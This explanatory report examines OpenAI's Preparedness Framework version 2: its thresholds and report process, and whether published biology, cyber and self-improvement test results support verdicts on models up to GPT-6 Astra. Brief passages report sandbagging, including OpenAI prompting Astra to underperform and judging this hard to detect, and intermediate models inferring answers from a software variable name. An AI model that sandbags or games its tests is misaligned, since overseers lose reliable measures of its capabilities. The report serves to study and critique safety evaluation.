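# OpenAI's Capabilities Reports, Safeguards Reports and Safety Advisory Group review

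## What is the Preparedness Framework, and what did the April 2025 version change?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a new AI model could help cause a catastrophe, and whether the protections around the model are good enough for release. OpenAI published the first version, a beta, on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the policy, but it was still applying version 2's thresholds in September.

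Version 2 splits the case for releasing a model into two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do and whether that crosses a danger threshold. If it does, a Safeguards Report covers the protections and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The reports are internal, but OpenAI publishes a system card with a model to describe its safety tests and safeguards.

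### Severe harm and the two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that helps someone commit fraud falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles such cases under other policies.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe in the sense above. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for every release the policy covers.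 Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

Each category has two thresholds. A model at High significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The definitions, slightly shortened, are these:

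| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic technical background) in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment attached, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
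| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
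| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research: either a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with what the tools available in 2021 could provide, so it cannot place a model below High in biology on the ground that rival models are just as helpful. Against the tools of 2025, a new model might add little, because a novice could by then ask many chatbots about pathogens.

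The requirements for a model rated High depend on the category. All three categories require security controls, which protect the model from theft and tampering. These controls are the only specific requirement for self-improvement. Biology and cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model outside the company. Only cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for, before large-scale internal use. The general standard for releasing a High model is that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for this standard.

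At the Critical level, OpenAI's duties begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 did not specify safeguards for this level, and for all three categories it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified them. OpenAI released its first model at this level, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and rated it Critical for cybersecurity in its *Safety overview* (2026).

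The framework also has a lower tier, below the Tracked Categories, called Research Categories. OpenAI thinks these could lead to severe harm, but considers the threats or the ways of measuring them too immature for formal thresholds. They include long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests), and nuclear and radiological weapons.

### The scorecard of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) worked quite differently, with four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each category had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical), and each level had a written definition. For weapons, a low-risk model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, while a medium-risk model gave real help to experts. A high-risk model enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant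 field to create such a weapon, and a critical-risk model enabled anyone to create a known one.

OpenAI recorded two ratings for each category in a Scorecard. It would determine the first by testing the model without mitigations (protective measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests), including versions it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It would determine the second by running the same tests with the mitigations on. OpenAI could deploy a model only if every rating after mitigation was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if every such rating was high or below. OpenAI (2025) still described this rule as in force in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments.

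This method is attractive because it applies one procedure twice and has a public pass mark, but the second rating shows only that the model refused the questions as the testers worded them. Suppose that a model without mitigations can talk a biology student through a failed laboratory procedure, and so rates high. OpenAI trains it to refuse such questions and runs the test again. The model refuses, scores close to zero, and drops to low. A determined user will rephrase the questions or try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the training to refuse.

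OpenAI had anticipated part of this. In the beta, it committed to looking for the "worst known case" when testing the safeguarded model too, which would presumably include attempts to break the refusals (OpenAI, 2023). But a capability test cannot measure protections outside the model. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a suspicious account and bans it an hour later, that may well prevent an attack, but it won't change the score. Identity checks on customers don't change the score either.

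In the change log to version 2, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and promised to assess each safeguard and its efficacy more thoroughly. It did not explain the flaw, so the account above is inferred, though it fits the new approach well. Under version 2, OpenAI lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and chooses how to measure whether each safeguard works.

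The drawback of replacing "medium" with "sufficiently minimize" is that version 2 doesn't define the new term. The beta did define "medium", though roughly, and OpenAI itself described the beta's levels as speculative. Version 2 requires better evidence about safeguards than the beta did, but it leaves the people reading that evidence to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This seems odd, because its release rule had depended on the word "medium" two months earlier. Perhaps only the line between medium and high ever affected decisions; version 2 keeps a line there. The *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which OpenAI dated the same day as version 2, still used the old vocabulary, describing a scorecard of "post-mitigation risk".

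### Why two reports

The main reason OpenAI gave for the rewrite was that it would soon be unable to rely on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause severe harm. Until then, it wrote, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. On OpenAI's account, then, no release had yet depended on the rating after mitigation, so the flaw in that rating would only start to matter with the first model capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI thought that model was close, and described itself as "on the cusp of systems that can do new science".

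OpenAI also made the change because advances in reasoning had let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and slow expert testing could not keep up. Version 2 therefore relies on automated tests, with occasional slower studies to check that those tests measure the right thing.

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the Capabilities Report as the old Scorecard renamed and the Safeguards Report as the addition. That description fits the first half of the Scorecard, the rating before mitigation, but the new framework dropped the second half, the rating after mitigation.

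OpenAI notes in a footnote that its two reports parallel the updated Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. An October 2024 update had already introduced a Capability Report, on whether a model has reached a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on whether the required protections are in place.

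OpenAI redefined the danger levels at the same time, which makes ratings from before and after April 2025 hard to compare. It removed persuasion from the framework because, in its view, persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Version 2 also lowered some thresholds and raised others. In cybersecurity, a model at the beta's Critical level could break into "all software projects", while version 2 requires only many hardened critical systems. In autonomy, the beta's examples of Critical included a model that could find and confirm a doubling of computing efficiency on its own, which is much less than the sustained fivefold speed-up in the table above. The beta also rated a model High if it helped an expert develop a new biological threat, even a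 weak one, because that would be an early sign of worse to come. Version 2 counts a new threat only if it is highly dangerous, and then rates the model Critical.

### Which releases the policy covers

None of these requirements apply to a release that falls outside the policy, so a good deal hangs on the rule about coverage. Version 2 covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the corresponding risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

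- every frontier model it plans to release externally
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it
- a minor update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

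The exemption for risks already addressed seems sensible. If OpenAI has built and tested protections for a model rated High in biology, and releases a slightly better successor with the same protections, a second full review may add little. But someone has to judge whether the old report still fits the new model, and what counts as a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, before the new model has a Capabilities Report of its own. The SAG makes the final decision in ambiguous cases, and version 2 does not commit OpenAI to publishing that decision. The beta had at least one numerical trigger, under which OpenAI would repeat its tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. Version 2 has no equivalent, and it does not define "frontier model" beyond giving OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as examples.

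That label can affect whether OpenAI publishes a system card for a model, as it did with GPT-4.1. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers without a card on 14 April 2025, the day before version 2 came out. The model beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The security testing company SplxAI then found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. A month after the launch, with version 2 in force, OpenAI put the model into ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave free users a smaller version (TechCrunch, 2025).

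SplxAI's result concerns misuse in general, not harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the missing system card does not prove that OpenAI skipped the internal tests. OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 was well below any High threshold, because the SAG found that o3, a stronger model released the same week, did not reach High in any category. OpenAI reported that finding in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, its first under version 2. But anyone outside the company who wanted to check OpenAI's claim about GPT-4.1 had only the word "frontier" to rely on.

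### From test to release

For a model that the policy does cover, version 2 sets out this order of events:

1. OpenAI runs its Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that serve as proxies for the thresholds. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the danger level.
2. OpenAI compiles the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that should affect how to read them, and submits it to the SAG.
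3. The SAG determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can first ask for a deep dive, such as expert testing or a laboratory study. If it finds that the model has crossed no threshold, it can recommend no further action, and steps 4 and 5 fall away.
4. For a model over a threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report. This maps each route to severe harm to its protections, and gives their measured effect, the residual risk (what remains with the protections in place) and the limits of the evidence. Work on the protections can start earlier if the model looks likely to cross.
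5. The SAG judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger protections or a more restricted release.
6. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designated person, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. It can act without the SAG, and the board can reverse it.
7. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for release, in practice through the system card. If the model is over a High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. It may summarize or redact any of this, for example to protect intellectual property.

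## How does a Capabilities Report lead to a verdict that a threshold is or is not crossed?

OpenAI tests a model for skills that an attacker would need, because no test measures severe harm directly. OpenAI can't, for example, give the model to novices and count how many of them build a biological weapon. The SAG infers from the test scores whether the model has crossed a threshold. Version 2 of the framework gives rules for some steps of this inference and leaves the rest to the SAG's judgment.

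### From threat model to report

OpenAI starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. The SAG reviews and approves the threat model. In its biology tests, OpenAI divides the making of a weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts developed the tests, which cover topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. OpenAI checks whether the model gives useful information and whether it can use the relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online.

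Suppose one of the Scalable Evaluations is a set of questions about failed experiments, with an indicative threshold of 60%. A model that scores 65% "may have reached" the danger level, in OpenAI's wording. Because OpenAI sets the threshold in advance, nobody can quietly raise it after seeing the score of a model the company wants to release.

But version 2 contains no indicative thresholds and no method for choosing them. It doesn't name the tests either, though it points to past system cards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the tests will change over time, but objects that without specifics it is very hard to know how far to trust them.

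The Capabilities Report needs to include only the test scores and notes on how to interpret them, such as a warning that some test questions had leaked into the model's training data. It does not have to estimate how much better an attacker might do than OpenAI's own testers.

### The "not crossed" verdict as an argument

If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the SAG "may conclude" that the model lacks High or Critical capability. OpenAI doesn't spell out why low scores would justify that conclusion. For the High threshold in biology, the reasoning presumably goes like this:

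1. The threat model correctly names the skills that a novice attacker lacks and that a model over the threshold would supply.
2. The tests stand in for those skills.
3. If the model were over the threshold, an attacker could get it to score at least the indicative value.
4. No attacker could get a higher score out of the model than OpenAI's testers did.
5. The testers' scores fall short of the indicative value.
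6. Therefore, the model is not over the threshold.

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. For a single test, S is the score OpenAI measured, A is the best score an attacker could get, and T is the indicative threshold. By premise 3, a model over the capability threshold has A ≥ T. By premise 4, A ≤ S, and by premise 5, S < T. It follows that A < T, so by modus tollens the model is not over the capability threshold.

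Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to believe premise 3, but the deduction doesn't use them directly. The argument depends most on premise 3. Checking premise 5 only takes reading a number off a results sheet, and OpenAI can make premise 4 more plausible by testing harder. But premise 3 is a claim about how dangerous models would score, and nobody can test one until it exists, so OpenAI has to predict the result. If it sets the indicative threshold too high, the first model to cross the capability threshold will score below the indicative one.

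This could happen if the threat model leaves out a skill. Perhaps most novices fail because they give up after ruining several cultures, and a model that keeps records and suggests the next step would help them succeed, even though it does only moderately well on exam questions. The tests might also be poor proxies for the skills. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats could be worse, and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model that was weak in virology but excellent at chemical synthesis could score low on those tests and still be dangerous.

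The High threshold is also too vague to show where the indicative value should lie. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the definition for biology could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or one that enables all of them. The most gifted novice in ten thousand may need only a little help, so a model with a mediocre score could be enough, while enabling nearly everyone would take a far better model. Until OpenAI says which it means, an outsider can't tell whether an indicative value of 60% is cautious or too high.

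The argument needs a small change for AI self-improvement because there is no attacker. The relevant skills are those of a good research engineer, and premises 3 and 4 are about whoever can get the most work out of the model.

### How hard OpenAI has to push the model

Premise 4, that no attacker could do better than the testers, depends on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. OpenAI commits to testing at the most capable settings and with the best scaffolds currently available, which are software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. It also commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses the questions, because testers could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

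The effort should also match the access that attackers will have. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so OpenAI says it would, for example, fine-tune a model before testing if it planned to release the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats, and in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles in a coding environment. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. This comparison doesn't need a separate indicative threshold, but if the verdict on o3 was wrong, the verdict on gpt-oss could also be wrong.

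OpenAI can skip the fine-tuning for a model whose weights stay private, but premise 4 then depends on nobody stealing the weights. This is somewhat circular, because version 2 requires High-standard security controls only for models that OpenAI has already found to be High.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI itself regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. In the notation above, this means A ≥ S, so attackers can do at least as well as the testers did. But the argument requires A ≤ S.

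Adding a margin, M, for what better elicitation might gain repairs the argument. If A is at most S + M, the verdict follows whenever S + M < T. With an indicative threshold of 60% and a score of 55%, the argument holds with a margin of three points but not with a margin of ten. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same objection. It says that testing is meant to put an upper bound on capabilities, that a safety buffer could supply one, and that OpenAI does not mention a buffer.

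OpenAI does write that it will "incorporate this uncertainty" into its assessments, and it may have done so by setting the indicative thresholds well below the level where danger begins, which would work as well as a margin on the score. But version 2 doesn't say that it did. The closest it comes is a proposed response to sandbagging, which is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or use "a conservative upper bound" on the score the model would get without sandbagging. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets AI laws in California and the European Union, refers to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their sizes.

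Even a sound verdict holds only for the conditions OpenAI tested. Thezvi therefore argues that OpenAI should state those conditions with the rating. For example, it could say that a model is below a threshold as long as users cannot fine-tune it and have only certain scaffolds. Version 2 partly addresses this by requiring another review after a significant change, such as enabling fine-tuning.

### What a high score shows

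A score above the indicative threshold does not prove that the model is dangerous. A model might diagnose every failed experiment in a test yet be little use to a novice who can't describe what went wrong. OpenAI accepts this in the governance framework, writing that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

In version 2, OpenAI says it aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that are truly over the threshold, and recall is the share of models truly over the threshold that the tests flag. A "not crossed" verdict depends on recall, because the danger is that the tests miss a model over the threshold. A "crossed" verdict would depend on precision if it were based on scores alone. Lowering the indicative threshold generally improves recall but causes more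 false alarms. Few models are near these thresholds, so OpenAI can't have much data for estimating either figure.

Deep dives should help here. For example, researchers could have novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with and without the model, to check whether a high score goes with real assistance. The same study could check premise 3 by showing whether a model with a low score helps novices a great deal. Thezvi considers it very unwise to rely on automated tests alone anywhere near the borderline.

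OpenAI does not require a deep dive in such cases, though. Version 2 calls one "appropriate" if the SAG decides it needs more evidence. Even when automated tests suggest that a model may be at or near Critical, the SAG "retains discretion" over when to ask for one. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

### When the tests disagree

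OpenAI runs several tests in each category. The May 2026 system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* has four in its biology section and at least three in its cybersecurity section. Version 2 has no rule for combining the results when some scores are above their indicative thresholds and others are below.

The right rule for combining test scores would depend on the threat model. If an attacker needs every tested skill and can't get the missing ones elsewhere, a single low score is enough to rule the threshold out. Biology may be partly like this, since a novice who can't obtain the materials can't use the laboratory advice. If the tests cover alternative routes to the same harm, every score has to be low to rule the threshold out. This is the case for the High threshold in cybersecurity, which a model can reach either by carrying out whole operations or just by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.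 A poor result on the first would be little evidence about the second.

OpenAI settles none of this in advance. Version 2 says that a finding that a model has reached a threshold is "informed by" the scores and also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", such as how robust the test methods are. It doesn't say this about findings that a model has not reached a threshold. Read literally, this means the SAG must weigh all the available evidence before finding that a threshold is crossed, but low scores can be enough to find that it isn't. In the governance framework a year later, OpenAI applied holistic judgment to both findings.

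### An invented example

Suppose OpenAI tests a new model for the High threshold in biology and gets the results below. The tests, thresholds and scores are made up.

| Invented test | Indicative threshold | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on laboratory protocols | 70% | 78% | Above |
| Diagnosing failed experiments from photographs | 45% | 52% | Above |
| Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | 75% | 61% | Below |
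| Obtaining materials online | 40% | 22% | Below |

The SAG could find that the model has crossed the threshold. It might reason that novices mostly need help with protocols and failed experiments, and that the two low scores are lower bounds because a better scaffold could raise them.

The SAG could also ask for a deep dive, which seems the most sensible choice. But suppose the resulting laboratory study finds that novices complete four steps out of ten with the model and three without it. The SAG would then have five pieces of evidence but still no rule for combining them.

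It is less clear whether the SAG could go straight to "not crossed". It could argue that a novice who can't get the materials can't proceed, and that the model may have seen the protocol questions during training. OpenAI ties this verdict to cases where the tests "did not cross their indicative thresholds", which most naturally means that none of them did. But OpenAI never forbids the verdict when some scores are high, and it introduces the three options with "these can include", so the list is not exhaustive. A SAG that wanted to clear this model could defend doing so under version 2.

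Clearer scores would not determine the verdict either. If all four were low, the SAG "may" find that the model is below the threshold, but it could still order more research. Four high scores would indicate only that the model may have crossed the threshold.

### The case for judgment

A good reason not to base the verdict on test scores alone is that tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on the company's hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. Once most models score near the top of a test, it can no longer distinguish dangerous models from merely capable ones, and a rule that counted every high score as a crossing would flag both.

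A mechanical rule can also wrongly clear a model. If a fault in the testing software stops the model from using its tools, the model will score badly, but a person who reads the transcripts should notice the fault. Judgment can also be more cautious than the scores require. After that rise in hacking scores, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

These are reasons not to let scores decide the verdict, but they don't explain why version 2 has no default for mixed results. OpenAI could, for example, have required a deep dive whenever any test crossed its indicative threshold and left the SAG free to interpret the results. That would catch stale tests and leaked questions, and a borderline model could no longer be cleared on the automated scores alone.

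In practice, OpenAI has sometimes used a stricter default than the one it wrote down. It says in the governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. It did something similar with its model Astra in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It tightened its security controls while testing continued. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that by 1 September it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold.

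Under version 2 as written, if premise 3 or 4 fails, the argument for "not crossed" fails but the question stays open, and the SAG can decide it either way. If OpenAI had to treat a model as dangerous until it could rule the danger out, the same failure would mean that the model needs safeguards. But OpenAI has not made this default a rule, and describes it as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution".

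## Do the published test results support the capability verdicts?

OpenAI's published scores support some of its verdicts much better than others. The support is strongest for the most alarming verdict, that GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and weakest for the verdict that the same model was below High for AI self-improvement.

### Two verdicts from 2025

In its first finding under version 2, in April 2025, the SAG found that o3 and o4-mini were below High in every category. The scores that OpenAI (2025) published in the system card support this for cybersecurity and self-improvement. Neither model could break into OpenAI's two simulated networks, even with a rough plan from the testers. They succeeded only when the testers gave them partly written solution code. Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges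 and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In self-improvement, o3 was far below the level of a very good research engineer. It reproduced 44% of a sample of code changes by OpenAI's own staff and scored 18% on a test of replicating AI research papers from scratch.

The verdict on biology was closer, and OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score. On a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but not the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI did not say in the card which of the two scores was its indicative threshold. On ProtocolQA,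 a test of working out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, o3 scored below an expert baseline of 54%.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, later counted o3 as above expert baselines on three of the four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, so by METR's count the finding that o3 was below High in biology depended heavily on that one test.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the SAG found that even the version fine-tuned for dangerous skills was below High. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They found early on that the model was weakest at debugging laboratory protocols, so they built a training set for that skill. The model still fell short of human experts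 on ProtocolQA. Having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise its score on the tacit-knowledge test.

This is good evidence for premise 4, that no attacker could get a higher score out of the model than the testers did. But the case for release relied on the comparison with o3, where the margin was small. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but about as well as o3 on average across four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. If o3 was on the cusp of High, this model was too, and OpenAI could never withdraw it after release.

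### What METR could check

METR reviewed the fine-tuning method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its write-up. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. At the start, OpenAI gave METR a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The review was narrow in scope, as OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

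Within those limits, METR could examine premise 4. It made 17 recommendations. By its own count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven about drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six about adding or improving tests. One of those two concerned ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overstated the models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

METR could not check premise 3, that a model over the capability threshold would score at least the indicative value. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how the pre-registration worked. METR could therefore confirm that OpenAI had tried hard to get high scores from the model, but not that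 the scores were low enough to rule out a High rating.

### Is Astra at High in biology?

By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing indicative thresholds for its biology tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has these results for the High level:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
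| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished laboratory protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

A refusal can look like ignorance, so the adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer. This matters most for the tacit-knowledge test, where the raw score is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60 and the adjustment adds another 16. Astra would also have passed the threshold under a stricter method, which assumes it would have done as well on the 16 questions it refused as on the other 44, where it got 38 right (86%).

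Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It gave no rule for drawing that conclusion from three out of four. By METR's count, o3 showed the same pattern in 2025, beating three expert baselines and missing ProtocolQA, but the SAG put it below High. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI has since replaced one of the tests and changed how it scores another. Still, the number of tests passed can't have decided both cases.

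The thresholds are also inconsistent. On three of the tests, OpenAI uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but on the tacit knowledge test it uses the experts' consensus, which is harder to beat. If the tacit knowledge threshold were the 80th-percentile score of 63%, Astra would have passed without any adjustment for refusals, and o3 would have passed 17 months earlier.

Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA is only 45%, even though the best version of o3 scored between 42% and 54% in April 2025. This may be partly because OpenAI corrected the test in between. But Astra beats the expert threshold on unpublished protocols, which ought to be harder, so some of ProtocolQA's questions or its grading may be at fault. OpenAI has already dropped one of its self-improvement tests, partly because some of the problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. If ProtocolQA is faulty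 too, that would undermine the 2025 verdicts more than this one, because they relied on models failing it.

OpenAI is also considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may be near the highest scores these tests can usefully measure. That would leave one test above its threshold and one below.

None of the four tests involves a novice at a laboratory bench, which is the situation the High threshold describes, and OpenAI says that further laboratory studies could change the rating. The written tests still seem to be enough for a precautionary verdict. OpenAI only had to find that it couldn't rule the danger out, and Astra scored twice as high as the 80th-percentile expert on virology troubleshooting. SecureBio's own testing supports this. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On a separate test about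 human pathogens, Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Is Astra below Critical in biology?

At the Critical level, the concern shifts from novices to experts developing new threats, or to a model that does all the engineering itself. OpenAI judged Astra to be below this level based on four tests, three of them new. In all four, the model has to predict the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished.

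| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses of bacteria evolve alongside plasmids, small rings of DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

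The scores for the coronavirus and bacterial-virus tests come from a helpful-only version of Astra, so refusals don't explain them.

Premise 5, that the scores fall short, is clearly true, and most of the shortfalls are large. The gene-therapy score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model put all the variants in the right order and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Astra misses the gene-therapy threshold by 12%, the protein threshold by a third and the coronavirus threshold by 40%. The last test measures how much probability the model gave to the mutations that actually appeared. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure, the gap of 3.18 means that Astra typically gave those mutations about 24 times less probability than the threshold requires (e^3.18 ≈ 24).

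Premise 3 is much harder to defend. At the High level, OpenAI could give the same questions to human experts and use their scores. It has no such comparison at the Critical level, because no human or model is known to be dangerous at a particular score. OpenAI says that setting a threshold is "difficult" for each of the three new tests. It based all three thresholds partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the bacterial viruses it also used a statistical baseline drawn from past mutations. It calls all four thresholds preliminary. If the experts had favoured 0.50 for the gene-therapy test, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would both have crossed it. The other three thresholds would have to be badly wrong to change the result.

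All four tests are about novel design, which is one of five bottlenecks OpenAI listed for an attacker at this level after a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. The others are creative ideation, help with laboratory work, help with operations, and laboratory automation. Testing only novel design could be enough if nobody can make a new threat without it. OpenAI adds that the protein test is more constrained than an open-ended design problem, so a model that does badly on it probably can't solve the open-ended kind.

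But the first route to Critical involves an expert working with the model, and an expert doesn't need perfect predictions, because even a rough ranking of candidates can save a good deal of laboratory work. SecureBio also found that a helpful-only Astra could rebuild published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert could use such specialised models for the predictions that Astra makes badly. This suggests that the four tests could miss a Critical model, though it doesn't show that Astra is one.

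OpenAI's earlier tests for this level show how easily that can happen. OpenAI had relied on three, and it retired two of them with the Astra card. In one, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Astra scored 0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI also found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out from the name of a software variable that only one candidate was correct. The other retired test graded the model's DNA designs against another AI system's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the model had learned to copy that system's mistakes.

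OpenAI ran experiments in which it told Astra to underperform on purpose, and concluded that it would probably not catch this reliably. This weakens premise 4 for every "not crossed" verdict on the model.

OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), filled some of the gaps in coverage. It lists the tests behind each verdict separately from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which scores counted. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new exploratory tests of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, whether it can invent new methods in computational biology, and how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out alone. These tests are much closer to ideation and automation than anything in the September set.

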